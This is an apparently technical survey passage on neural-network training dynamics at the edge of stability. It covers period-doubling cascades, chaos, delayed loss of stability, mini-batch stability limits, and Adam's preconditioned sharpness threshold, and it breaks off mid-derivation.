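The curvature at each minimum is 2, so ηλ equals 2η. The period-two orbit loses stability at ηλ = 2.472. In the simulations in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, period four appeared at ηλ = 2.48 and period eight near 2.58. From about 2.62, the weight did not settle into any orbit of period 64 or less.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, locates the end of the cascade at η ≈ 1.3023, or ηλ ≈ 2.605. Infinitely many doublings fit below this value because each orbit is stable over a shorter range of η than the one before. The ratio between the lengths of successive ranges tends to 4.669, the Feigenbaum constant, which is the same for a large class of maps. Above this value of η, the motion is mostly chaotic, meaning it stays bounded but never repeats, and two weights that start close together soon move apart. Some short ranges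 of η within the chaotic region have a stable periodic orbit.

The textbook example of such a cascade is the logistic map, x → μx(1 − x), a simple model of a population with limited resources. Its graph is a single hump. The double well also gives a one-hump map if we follow s = u², which ignores which well the weight is in:

s → s(1 − η(s − 1))²

The two maps reach the same milestones in the same order:

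| Milestone | Logistic map, μ | Double well, η | Double well, ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period two appears | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Period four appears | 3.449 | 1.236 | 2.472 |
| Cascade ends | 3.570 | 1.302 | 2.605 |
| Weight can leave the hump | 4 | 1.598 | 3.196 |
| Almost every start diverges | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The maps differ in the last two rows. When μ exceeds 4, the logistic map's maximum value lies outside the interval under the hump, and a state that lands outside that interval diverges. In the double well, a weight that leaves the hump lands in the other well. From η ≈ 1.6 it therefore hops irregularly between the wells, and it stays bounded until η = 2. At exactly η = 2, if u = √2 cos φ, each step triples the angle φ and flips the sign of u. The motion is chaotic because a small difference in angle also triples at every step.

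Hofmann points out that this behavior is classical, since gradient descent on the double well is a rescaled version of a cubic map that mathematicians have studied since the 1970s. The whole cascade takes place at learning rates no more than about 30% above the stability threshold. Adding layers barely changes this. Hofmann measured the effect for a chain of equal weights whose product should be 1. As the chain grows from two weights toward infinitely many, the start of period four moves from 1.236 to 1.252 times the threshold, and the end of the cascade moves from 1.302 to 1.327 times the threshold.

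### A linear network with one training example

Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found the same cascade in a two-layer linear network trained with squared error on a single example. However many weights the network has, two numbers are enough to describe its training. One is the error e, the output minus the target y. The other is the trace of the Hessian, which equals the sharpness when the error is zero, and which they also write as λ. One step of gradient descent gives

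e′ = e [1 − ηλ + η²k e(e + y)]

λ′ = λ − 4ηk e(e + y) + η²k e²λ

Here k is the squared length of the input divided by an "effective width", which depends on how the network scales its weights. With k = 1, these are also the equations for the two-weight loss ½(uv − y)².

The first equation adds a correction to the parabola rule. The second describes both progressive sharpening and the feedback that limits it. While the output is positive but below the target, e(e + y) is negative and λ rises. Once the error alternates in sign, the oscillation lowers λ by about ηk e²(4 − ηλ) per step, as in self-stabilization. In the catapult case, the target is zero and λ can only fall.

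#### Fixed points

The two equations have a line of fixed points and three isolated ones:

- On the line e = 0, the network fits its example exactly. Such a solution is stable if ηλ < 2. The flattest one has λ = 2y√k.
- At e = −y and λ = 0, all the weights are zero. This is a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others.
- At e = ±2/(η√k), with λ = 4/η ± 2y√k, the weights that determine the output flip their signs at every step, which leaves the output and λ unchanged. Both points are unstable. The one with positive error corresponds to the double-well orbit that alternates between the wells.

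The saddle at zero is consistent with the explanation that sharpness dips early in training because the weights shrink. From many starting points, training first moves toward the saddle and stays near it for a while before the weights grow. Kalra and colleagues checked this in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the size of the weights fell and rose together with the sharpness. When they set the last layer to zero at the start, the dip disappeared.

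#### The critical learning rate

The flattest solution becomes unstable when η exceeds

η_c = 1/(y√k)

Above this critical learning rate, no exact solution is stable. Training then approaches the line λ = 2√k(e + y), on which the two layers are balanced in size, and keeps oscillating there. Let s be the output divided by the target and r = η/η_c. On this line,

s → s(1 − r(s − 1))²

which is the double-well map with r in place of η. The period-two orbit is therefore stable from η_c to 1.236η_c, and the cascade ends at 1.302η_c.

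Because λ is proportional to s on this line, the curvature goes through the same cascade as the output. At r = 1.05, for example, ηλ alternates between 1.60 and 2.50. In a run of the full two-variable model with η_c = 0.5, Kalra and colleagues saw the cascade, followed by chaos, at learning rates up to η ≈ 0.8. Training diverged at higher rates.

The model's loss oscillates at the edge without falling over time because the model has only one error to reduce. A real network can keep learning in many other directions, an important feature of training that the model leaves out.

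### Starting weights that never reach the edge

Training diverges if the learning rate is too high, so a network in this model can reach the edge of stability only if η_c is below the highest learning rate at which it still trains. Whether it is depends on the effective width. In the neural tangent parameterization, a scaling of the weights common in theoretical work, the effective width equals the actual width. In the maximal update parameterization (μP), which is designed so that very wide networks still learn features, the effective width is always 1.

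For an input of length 1, a target of 2, a width of 512 and initial weights of variance 1, the critical learning rate under the neural tangent parameterization is √512/2 ≈ 11.3. But λ starts near 2, so training diverges above a learning rate of about 4/λ = 2, well below the critical rate. Under μP, the critical rate is 0.5.

Kalra and colleagues tested the prediction on ReLU networks with four layers of width 512, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used both μP and the standard parameterization, which behaves much like the neural tangent parameterization.

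| Parameterization | Variance of initial weights | Sharpness during training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | Falls, levels off, then rises to 2/η |
| Standard | 2.0 | Falls and hardly recovers, even at a loss below 0.00001 |
| μP | 2.0 | Rises to 2/η, without an early dip at small learning rates |

In larger sweeps, small initial weights, a parameterization close to μP and a high learning rate relative to the initial sharpness all made networks more likely to reach the edge of stability. Convolutional networks and ResNets reached it from a wider range of starting weights than fully connected networks did. The boundary between networks that reach the edge and those that don't depends on the length of training, since some would reach it only after more steps.

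### Deep linear networks

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, studied linear networks of any depth that learn to reproduce a target matrix. They assume that the singular vectors of the layers are aligned with each other and with the target. Each singular value of the product then evolves independently. For depth L and a target singular value σ, its stability threshold is

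η = 2/(L σ^(2 − 2/L))

The largest singular value starts to oscillate first, and more follow as the learning rate rises, so the oscillation is confined to a few directions. With three layers and target singular values of 5 and 3, the first starts to oscillate at a learning rate of about 0.078 and the second at about 0.154.

Ghosh and colleagues prove this for oscillations of period two. They also prove that if the layers start out close in size and η is less than √2 times the threshold, the differences in size shrink while a singular value oscillates. For higher periods they rely on simulation, in which the singular values and the Hessian eigenvalues in a three-layer network went through a period-doubling cascade to chaos.

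The alignment assumption is strong. Chen and Bruna's two-layer factorization runs lacked perfect alignment and diverged at learning rates below the threshold at which the second singular value would also begin to oscillate.

### Random data and real images

Kalra and colleagues looked for the period-doubling cascade in networks trained on thousands of examples by recording the sharpness late in training at many learning rates. In a two-layer linear network trained on 5,000 random inputs with unrelated random labels, the period of the sharpness's oscillation doubled repeatedly as the learning rate rose, as in the one-example model.

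When the same kind of network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, its sharpness at each learning rate filled a continuous band of values instead of jumping between a few. At low learning rates, the sharpness mostly drifted slowly and stayed correlated over many steps. Faster oscillations like those of the cascade appeared on top of the drift only at higher learning rates. The sharpness also formed bands in convolutional networks, in ResNets, and in fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

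Further experiments identified two causes of the bands. The first is the structure of natural images, which vary strongly along a few directions and weakly along many others, so the singular values of the data fall off roughly as a power law. When Kalra and colleagues gave random inputs the same property, the linear network produced bands too. The second cause is nonlinearity. With random inputs and labels generated by another network, linear networks went through the cascade, but ReLU networks showed bands and slow drift.

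Kalra and colleagues tracked only the largest eigenvalue, but several are often at the edge together. A regular pattern involving several directions could therefore look like a continuous band in their measurements.

### A one-block transformer

In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Maor Farid measured several eigenvalues at once in a transformer with one block, two attention heads and a width of 32. The network learned to predict the next symbol in 64 short sequences generated by a random process with 12 symbols. Farid trained it by full-batch gradient descent at 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4, and repeated the sweep with three random seeds.

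In each sweep, 48 of the 56 runs trained successfully, and none of them settled at a fixed point. To isolate the oscillation, Farid removed the slow downward trend from the last 400 values of the loss and computed the correlation between consecutive values. A correlation of −1 means perfect alternation. Below η = 0.05, the median correlation was between −0.99 and −0.97, so the loss alternated almost perfectly, while the size of the alternation changed slowly, as it does in self-stabilization. For η of 1 or more, the median was between −0.66 and −0.32, and the oscillation was irregular. Farid does not claim a full cascade, because 400 steps of a drifting loss are too few to identify periods longer than two.

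#### Curvature above the threshold

Farid then continued 26 of the successful runs and computed the six largest Hessian eigenvalues at pairs of consecutive steps. At every step, between two and six of these eigenvalues exceeded 2/η, and the largest was 5% to 14% above it. Yet the average curvature along the steps that training took was within 0.2% of 2/η in every run, consistent with Litman's identity.

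These results are consistent because the steps were only partly aligned with the sharpest direction, and a step that combines directions of different curvature has an intermediate curvature. The sharpest direction also kept changing, with a median angle of 86 degrees between the top eigenvectors at consecutive steps. In a simple two-point orbit, by contrast, the weights move back and forth along one line.

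The rapid changes also affect measurements of sharpness. Power iteration, a common method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the top eigenvector. When Farid started each estimate from the previous step's vector, the estimated sharpness was only 2% to 7% above the threshold. Some earlier reports that sharpness hovers just above 2/η may therefore understate how far above it is.

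Farid also measured how quickly nearby training runs separate. The largest average growth factor for a small deviation over two steps ranged from 0.9998 to 1.019 across runs. At 1.019, a deviation takes about 74 steps to double, whereas in the double well at η = 2 it typically triples in one step. Any chaos in this transformer was therefore weak.

### Chaos that looks like noise

Gradient descent can also become chaotic without going through a cascade. Kalra and colleagues credit Kong and Tao with the first demonstration of chaotic gradient descent, in 2020. Kong and Tao considered losses with structure on two scales, such as a wide bowl covered in tiny ripples, and a learning rate suited to the bowl but much too high for the ripples. The weight then never settles, and its position over time follows a fixed probability distribution even though the algorithm involves no randomness.

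For example, adding the ripple 0.001 cos(1000x) to the bowl-shaped loss ½x² changes the loss by at most 0.001 but raises the maximum curvature from 1 to about 1,000. A learning rate of 0.1 is well below the bowl's threshold of 2 but about 50 times the threshold for the sharpest ripples. At each step, the ripple's gradient moves the weight by up to 0.1 in a direction that depends on its exact position, while the bowl's gradient pulls it back toward the center. The weight's path looks like a random walk inside the bowl.

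### The boundary between training and divergence

Training diverges when the learning rate is high enough. In 2024 Sohl-Dickstein mapped the boundary between learning rates that train small networks and those that make them diverge, and found that it is fractal, with more detail appearing at every magnification. Farid reproduced the effect in a tanh network with 16 hidden units and eight training points, using a separate learning rate for each of the two layers. The boundary was still jagged at 25 times magnification.

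The boundary of the Mandelbrot set similarly separates the values of c for which the iteration z → z² + c, started at zero, stays bounded from those for which it diverges. For real numbers, this iteration is the logistic map in other coordinates.

The one-block transformer may also have such a boundary. With one random seed, every run at a learning rate of 2.04 or more diverged. With the other two seeds, successful and failed runs were interleaved at learning rates from about 1.5 to 2.5, and one of these seeds trained successfully at 2.47 but diverged at 1.68. This is probably because a small change in the learning rate changes the path of an irregular run, and so whether it reaches a point from which it cannot recover. However, a grid of 56 learning rates is too coarse to show that the boundary is fractal. Close to the limit, one successful run is weak evidence that a slightly lower learning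 rate will also work.

### How much of the cascade appears in networks

| Behavior | Small models | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Period two | Proved for the double well and for aligned deep linear networks | Near-perfect alternation of the loss in the one-block transformer |
| Periods four, eight and higher | Classical theory for the double well, simulation for deep linear networks | Measured in linear networks on synthetic data, missing on real images |
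| Chaos | Exact solution for the double well at η = 2 | Weak or absent in the one-block transformer |
| Fractal boundary | Measured in networks with one hidden layer | Mixed successes and failures in the one-block transformer |

The one-example model suggests why the higher periods are missing. Its cascade starts only when even the flattest solution is too sharp. At that point λ can't fall any further, so raising η raises ηλ. A network that can still move to flatter regions responds to a higher learning rate by lowering its sharpness. In the transformer sweeps, η varied by a factor of about 100, but ηλ ended between 2.00 and 2.42 in every successful run, below the 2.47 that the double well needs for period four. That threshold depends on the loss, but the comparison shows that self-stabilization can keep a network near the first step of the cascade over a wide range of learning rates.

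## What changes when sharpness drifts slowly across the threshold

Textbook bifurcation theory describes a system's long-run behavior at each fixed value of a parameter. To draw the diagrams for the double well, for example, one fixes ηλ, runs the map until it settles, and records the orbit. In training, however, the learning rate η usually stays fixed while the sharpness λ climbs toward the threshold, and once the weights oscillate, the oscillation pushes λ back down. One can therefore object that λ is a variable of the system rather than a parameter, so results for fixed λ may not apply to training.

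### Parameters that move

Mathematicians have studied part of this problem for decades. According to *On stability loss delay for dynamical bifurcations* (2009), classical bifurcation theory treats parameters as fixed, and a system whose parameter moves can behave drastically differently from what the theory predicts. Moving parameters are common outside optimization, and Berglund gives three examples in *Dynamic bifurcations* (1999): the temperature in a chemical reactor, the climate around an ecosystem, and a supply voltage that an experimenter slowly turns up to find where a device starts to oscillate.

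The usual model is a slow-fast system, with a fast variable x and a slow one κ:

dx/dt = f(x, κ) and dκ/dt = εg(x, κ)

Here ε is a small number. In the simplest case, κ rises at a steady rate. *Dynamical phenomena connected with stability loss of equilibria and periodic trajectories* (Neishtadt and Treschev, 2021) also lets κ follow its own slow differential equation, and covers period doubling among other bifurcations. In the equations above, the rate g may depend on x, so the oscillation that κ causes can in turn affect κ. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) treats a related case, in which learning itself generates the control parameter, and still finds a bifurcation.

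Slow-fast theory therefore resolves the objection as long as the sharpness moves slowly. This is approximately true while the oscillation is small, because the oscillation's feedback on the sharpness grows with the square of the oscillation's size. In the earlier numerical example of self-stabilization, the feedback at x = 0.01 is only 2% of the upward drift. Until the oscillation is several times larger than that, the sharpness rises almost independently of it.

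### Contraction that has to be repaid

When the sharpness crosses the threshold slowly, the oscillation does not become visible right away, an effect called delayed loss of stability. Below the threshold, training shrinks any deviation from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, so the deviation is tiny by the time of the crossing and has to grow back before the oscillation is visible.

Let R be the sharpness divided by the stability threshold, so that the instability begins at R = 1. Let Λ(R) be the logarithm of the size of the largest multiplier, which is negative below the threshold and positive above it. If R rises by ρ per step, the logarithm of the deviation changes by approximately the integral of Λ over R, divided by ρ. A deviation that enters at R_in is back at its original size at the value R_out for which

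∫ Λ(R) dR = 0, taken from R_in to R_out

This is the entry-exit relation, and it contains neither ρ nor the size of the deviation. Halving the rate doubles the number of steps on both sides of the threshold but does not change R_out, so even a very slow sweep does not move the visible onset back to R = 1. For plain gradient descent, Λ = ln|1 − 2R|, and a sweep that starts at R = 0.75 exits at about 1.30.

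Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, worked out how Λ depends on R for momentum with β = 0.9. This version of momentum averages past gradients instead of adding them up, which puts the threshold at 38/η instead of 3.8/η, but R already accounts for this. For R between 0.0007 and 0.9993, the two multipliers are complex and have size √0.9, so Λ is −0.0527 throughout. Above the threshold, Λ rises steeply, to 0.15 at R = 1.01 and 0.57 at R = 1.1.

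A sweep that starts at half the threshold accumulates a contraction of 0.5 × 0.0527, or about 0.0263. The integral of Λ above the threshold reaches the same value at R = 1.080, which is the exit point. A sweep that starts at a tenth of the threshold accumulates 0.9 × 0.0527, or about 0.0474, and exits at 1.118. At a rate of ρ = 0.003, the relation implies roughly the following:

| Start of sweep (R) | Steps below the threshold | Deviation shrinks by a factor of | Exit point (R) | Steps above the threshold |
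|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 7 million | 1.118 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 6,500 | 1.080 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 6 | 1.029 | 10 |

The delay can make a soft onset look abrupt. As R drifts upward, the oscillation stays too small to see until R is well above 1, and by then the orbit it grows into is already large. A sudden spike in the training loss is therefore not evidence of a hard onset.

Most of the theory concerns continuous systems and the Hopf bifurcation. But *Extending Discrete Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory to Non-Hyperbolic Points* (Jelbart and Kuehn, 2023) notes that estimates of the delay for flip bifurcations in maps agree quantitatively with those for the Hopf case. The paper adds that the delay is sensitive to noise and to how smooth the system is.

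Smoothness affects the delay when the equilibrium moves as the parameter changes, as a valley floor does during training. Neishtadt (2026), in *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations*, explains that the delay is then inevitable if the system is analytic, meaning that its Taylor series reproduce it exactly, but that some infinitely differentiable systems lose stability without delay. A tanh network is analytic, but a ReLU network is not. The delay can also have an upper limit. In the Hopf case Neishtadt analyzes, all sweeps that start early enough leave the equilibrium at nearly the same point. Neither complication arises in Itin's calculation, where the minimum stays in place.

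### How noise erases the memory

The table assumes that nothing disturbs the deviation while it shrinks. In practice, rounding errors, mini-batch sampling and the motion of the other weights all disturb it. Once the deviation shrinks to the level of these disturbances, it stops shrinking, and where the sweep began no longer matters.

If s is the size of the deviation at the crossing and x_c is the size at which the oscillation counts as visible, the exit is approximately where

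∫ Λ(R) dR = ρ ln(x_c/s), taken from 1 to R_out

The rate ρ now matters. If the noise keeps the deviation at a hundredth of the visible size and momentum is 0.9, the exit is at about 1.053 for ρ = 0.003 and about 1.027 for ρ = 0.001, whatever the starting point. Itin treats the formula as a rough estimate because it ignores noise added after the crossing. With constant noise and a slow enough sweep, the deviation may even reach the visible size before sharpness reaches the threshold.

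For plain gradient descent, Λ is close to 2(R − 1) just above the threshold, so the left side is about (R_out − 1)² and the delay R_out − 1 is proportional to the square root of ρ ln(x_c/s). *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* gives a similar dependence on noise for a continuous system in which one minimum splits into two. In that system, the delay varies as √|log σ|, where σ is the noise strength. Because of the logarithm, even very weak noise shortens the delay considerably, and weakening the noise further lengthens the delay only a little.

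### A controlled sweep in a network

Itin tested the theory in a tanh network with two hidden layers of 128 units, using squared error and 2,000 FashionMNIST images. Each run first trained the network by full-batch gradient descent with momentum for 1,500 steps at R = 0.5, which brought the loss to about 0.016 and the sharpness to about 210. Itin then raised R at a chosen rate from a chosen starting value by resetting the learning rate at every step, rather than relying on progressive sharpening. The resets used sharpness estimates updated every five steps.

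To measure the deviation, Itin copied the network and shifted the copy's weights, usually by 10⁻⁶, along the sharpest direction. Both networks then took steps with the same learning rates, and the deviation was the distance between them along that direction. The exit was the point where this distance returned to its starting value. Itin did all calculations with 64-bit numbers because 32-bit rounding could have hidden a deviation that shrinks by many orders of magnitude.

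Itin made the prediction from the linear momentum equations for a single direction, using the measured sharpness, the actual learning rates and the size of the initial shift, with no fitted parameters. The main set had 81 sweeps with three random seeds, starting values of R from 0.1 to 0.97, and rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per step. In every sweep, the network and the linear model reached the exit at the same step, even though the deviation had first shrunk by up to eight orders of magnitude. In the median run, the largest difference between the two was 0.041% of the deviation's current size.

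The entry-exit relation is less exact than the linear model because it holds only in the limit of slow sweeps, but its predictions were still close. At ρ = 0.003, sweeps that started at R = 0.1 exited at 1.115, compared with a predicted 1.118. Those that started at 0.9 exited at 1.020, compared with a predicted 1.029. For starting values up to 0.9, the error was at most 0.010 at this rate and at most 0.004 at the slower rate of ρ = 0.001.

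Itin excluded three further sweeps, all at the slowest rate and starting at R = 0.5. In those, the unshifted copy developed its own oscillation, as large as the shift, before the deviation had grown back. The linear model was also less accurate at the slowest rate, with errors of up to 25% where the deviation was smallest. In one such case, using a smaller shift and re-estimating the sharpness at every step reduced the error from 25% to 1.9% without changing the exit point, which suggests that the error came from the measurement rather than the theory.

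#### Adding noise

Itin then added random noise to the gradient of the shifted copy, again at ρ = 0.003:

| Noise per weight | Exit point (R) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | Falls from 1.090 to 1.020 as the start moves closer to the threshold |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 to 1.06 for every start up to R = 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | As soon as R passes 1 |

The weakest noise shortened the longest delays, but the delay still depended somewhat on the starting point. With noise of 10⁻⁷, that dependence disappeared for sweeps that began at or below half the threshold. The strongest noise alone produced a deviation as large as the initial shift, so there was no earlier shrinkage for growth to reverse.

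Itin also compared each exit with many random simulations of the linear model. Of the 45 exits in these runs, 42 fell between the model's 10th and 90th percentiles, compared with the roughly 36 expected if the model were exact. The surplus comes partly from runs with strong noise, in which the network and the model both exited on the first step past the threshold.

This is strong evidence that delayed loss of stability occurs in a neural network, at least near the end of training, where the loss along the sharpest direction is almost exactly quadratic. Itin does not claim that the loss is this close to quadratic in every network. The test also provides little evidence about feedback, because a deviation of 10⁻⁶ is far too small to affect the sharpness.

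### When the sharpness is left to itself

In ordinary training, no one controls how fast the sharpness rises. If the delay works the same way there, networks whose sharpness rises faster should overshoot the threshold by more. Itin checked this with full-batch momentum on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In a tanh network, R rose by at most about 0.010 per step at the crossing and never went above 1.06. In nine runs of a ResNet-32, R rose by 0.04 or more per step at the crossing and peaked between 2.0 and 3.6. The other six, slower runs peaked at 1.17 or less.

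The trend is as predicted, but in 11 of the 15 ResNet runs, the peak was higher than the simplified model allowed for any starting deviation between 10⁻⁶ and 1. (Some of the runs used modified momentum methods that shorten large steps, and Itin adjusted R for the shorter steps.) Itin has not found out why these peaks were so high. The theory may not extend to runs in which sharpness crosses the threshold at 4% per step, because sharpness is then hardly a slow variable.

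A long delay can also lead to divergence when the sharpness rises by itself. Berthier's two-variable example diverges if nothing pushes the weights sideways, across the valley. Berthier conjectures that some such push, whether from the gradient, noise or rounding, is necessary for training to stay near the edge.

#### An orbit that the network undoes

Some of Itin's other experiments show what feedback changes, because they apply one optimizer to a loss with constant sharpness and to a real network. The optimizer is a version of momentum that shortens large steps. In suitable units, a momentum of size z moves the weights as if its size were s, where s + s³ = z. Small steps are almost unaffected, but a growing oscillation shortens its own steps until it stops growing. The result is a stable orbit of period two with

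s = √(R − 1)

For a linear model fitted to 2,000 FashionMNIST images, the Hessian never changes, so R is a fixed parameter. In all 39 runs above the threshold, ordinary momentum diverged, while the modified version settled into the predicted orbit. The size of the oscillation matched the formula with a relative error below 10⁻⁸.

In a tanh network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the same optimizer could also temporarily sustain an oscillation above the threshold. In one run R rose to 1.75, and the shorter steps compensated almost exactly for the excess sharpness. The sharpness then fell back to the ordinary threshold. In all 40 runs where R started at 1 or more, R ended within 1% of 1, where the formula gives an oscillation close to zero. The optimizer could have kept oscillating at a higher sharpness, but the oscillation kept pushing the sharpness down. This return to the threshold is common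 but not universal. With a related rule, s + s² = z, the final values of R ranged from 1.01 to 3.32.

#### What sets the size of the oscillation

With a fixed parameter and a soft onset, the size of the oscillation depends on how far the sharpness is above the threshold, and is zero at the threshold. Under self-stabilization, the balance point is exactly λ = 2/η, but the oscillation is not zero there because its size depends on α, the upward drift of the sharpness. If the drift doubles, the oscillation grows by a factor of √2 and the average sharpness stays the same.

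Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room near its set temperature in both mild and freezing weather, and only the heater's output shows how much heat the room is losing. In training, the learning rate determines the setting, the sharpness is the temperature, and the oscillation is the heater. Sweeping the learning rate is therefore not equivalent to sweeping R. In the one-block transformer of *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, R stayed close to 1 at every learning rate that trained successfully, with a median final value of 1.07.

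Sharpness counts as a slow parameter only if it changes much more slowly than the oscillation it controls. This condition fails once the oscillation feeds back on the sharpness, because the sharpness and the size of the oscillation then rise and fall together over the same few dozen steps. Only the flip from one side of the valley to the other is faster. Regis and Chewi distinguish a turbulent phase just after the crossing, when the gradient, loss and sharpness all fluctuate strongly, from a later steady phase with the sharpness at 2/η. A diagram for fixed sharpness describes neither the fluctuations in the turbulent phase nor the size of the oscillation in the steady phase.

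Such a diagram can still describe the path of training when the sharpness changes slowly enough. In Gan's two-weight model, where nothing pushes the sharpness up, the sharpness slowly falls to the threshold while the product of the weights stays near the two-point orbit for the current sharpness. The standard prediction for the amplitude therefore holds at every moment, even though training itself changes the sharpness.

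Two standard predictions still hold at the edge of stability under progressive sharpening. The instability begins when sharpness reaches 2/η, or the corresponding limit for momentum, although the oscillation becomes visible only later. The oscillation also alternates from step to step, because the multiplier crosses the stability limit at −1. A third prediction, that ηλ sets a steady amplitude, fails. The drift α is a better candidate for the controlling parameter, since the balanced oscillation exists only when α is positive and its amplitude grows as √α. But α also depends on the weights, so it too changes during training.

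## Mini-batches, adaptive optimizers and language-model pretraining

Unlike the experiments that revealed the 2/η threshold, ordinary training computes each step from a random mini-batch instead of the whole training set, and it usually uses Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. A stability limit still exists under both changes, but full-batch sharpness is no longer the right curvature to compare with it. Language-model pretraining often runs close to this limit, though two studies from 2026 disagree about whether this holds for small batches.

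### Why mini-batches lower the limit

Every mini-batch has its own loss, with its own gradient and Hessian, so the curvature changes from one step to the next. One weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose the loss of each training example is a parabola with its minimum at zero. Let a be the average curvature over the examples and s² its variance. A step on a batch with curvature c multiplies the weight by 1 − ηc. For batches of B independently drawn examples, the expected square of this multiplier is

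(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B

The expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if this number is below 1, which is the same as

ηa + (η/B)(s²/a) < 2

This is a condition for mean-square stability, which requires the expected squared distance to stay bounded. The average deviation would be misleading, because positive and negative deviations can cancel while both grow. Without sampling noise, the second term disappears and the condition becomes a < 2/η. With noise, the average curvature must be at least s²/(aB) below 2/η, so smaller batches require a flatter loss.

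For large batches, the first term in the condition dominates and limits the learning rate η. For small batches, the second term can dominate and limit the ratio η/B, in which case halving the batch size is as destabilizing as doubling the learning rate. Both limits also exist with many weights, but they then depend on how the whole Hessian varies between batches.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give an example with two equally likely losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ², and a batch size of 1. The curvatures are 1 and 3, so a = 2 and s² = 1, and the limit on η is 0.8 instead of 1. At η = 1, each step multiplies the weight by either 0 or −2. The expected square doubles at every step, yet the weight becomes zero the first time ½θ² is drawn and stays there. Meterez and colleagues call such a process Lyapunov stable. This criterion uses the expected logarithm of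 the distance from the minimum and describes a typical run. Mean-square stability is stricter because rare, very large excursions greatly increase the expected square.

### Batch sharpness

In neural networks trained with mini-batches, the full-batch sharpness levels off below 2/η, and it does so at lower values for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that reaches 2/η instead. They found one in batch sharpness, the curvature of each mini-batch loss along that mini-batch's own gradient:

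batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one mini-batch, and E is the average over mini-batches. If the mini-batch losses are quadratic and the batch sharpness is above 2/η, a step on average raises the loss on the mini-batch it was computed from.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet with plain SGD, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. At every batch size and learning rate they show, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near that value. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time, at a lower level.

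A plateau at 2/η does not by itself prove that curvature limits training, because SGD also oscillates in flat regions. A variant of batch sharpness with the full-batch Hessian in the numerator and the squared length of the full gradient in the denominator sits near 2/η whenever the weights oscillate, whatever the cause. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore changed the learning rate or batch size during training. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch after batch sharpness had reached 2/η caused a spike in the loss, while the same change made earlier only enlarged the oscillations. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch started a new round of progressive sharpening. The full-batch sharpness was below 2/η both before and after these changes, so it cannot have triggered the spikes.

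Batch sharpness predicts the stability limit only approximately. In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, batch sharpness is 2.8, which gives a limit on η of 0.71, while the limit for mean-square stability is 0.8. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that the mini-batch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a margin proportional to η. Their experiments cover only image classification and don't use momentum or Adam.

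#### A formula for the gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives how far the full-batch sharpness should settle below 2/η by adding gradient noise to the equations of self-stabilization. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction, y the difference between the sharpness and 2/η, and ζ the gradient noise along that direction, with variance σ². Then

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

As without noise, the sharpness stays constant on average only if the average of x² is 2α/β, where α measures progressive sharpening and β the strength of the feedback. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, so the factor 1 + ηy has to shrink the oscillation to compensate. This requires a negative y, and solving for it gives

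gap = ηβσ²/(4α)

With the values from the earlier self-stabilization example (η = 0.01, α = 50, β = 20,000), the gap equals σ². Noise with a variance of 10 would therefore hold the sharpness near 190 instead of 200.

The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be too. In a tanh network with a threshold of 200, the sharpness settled at 207.8 under full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap, measured from the full-batch level, scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, whereas the formula gives −1. A convolutional network had a much larger gap, with a sharpness of about 131 with batches of 50 and 202 with the full batch. These tests support the predicted scaling better than the predicted size of the gap, because the size is sensitive to how one measures α.

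Andreyev and Beneventano, however, found no power law between gap and batch size in their networks. They measured the gap from 2/η, and since full-batch sharpness is often slightly above 2/η, the choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. Their second objection is stronger. When they added artificial noise to full-batch gradients, the sharpness did not settle at the lower level, even, they report, when the noise had the same covariance as SGD's. Only noise that reweighted the training examples, and so also varied the Hessian, reproduced the gap. The formula includes only gradient noise, so it would predict a gap in both cases. It may therefore describe the effect of batch size in some networks but omit an important cause.

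### The threshold for Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training. Dividing by √v + ε gives weights with small recent gradients a larger effective learning rate. This rescaling is called preconditioning, and the diagonal matrix P with entries √v + ε is the preconditioner.

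What matters for stability is then the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. A single weight with curvature 100 and √v = 0.01, for instance, has a preconditioned curvature of 10,000. The limit follows from the one for Polyak momentum. Adam's average multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, which amounts to Polyak momentum with the learning rate (1 − β₁)η, so the threshold is

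(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

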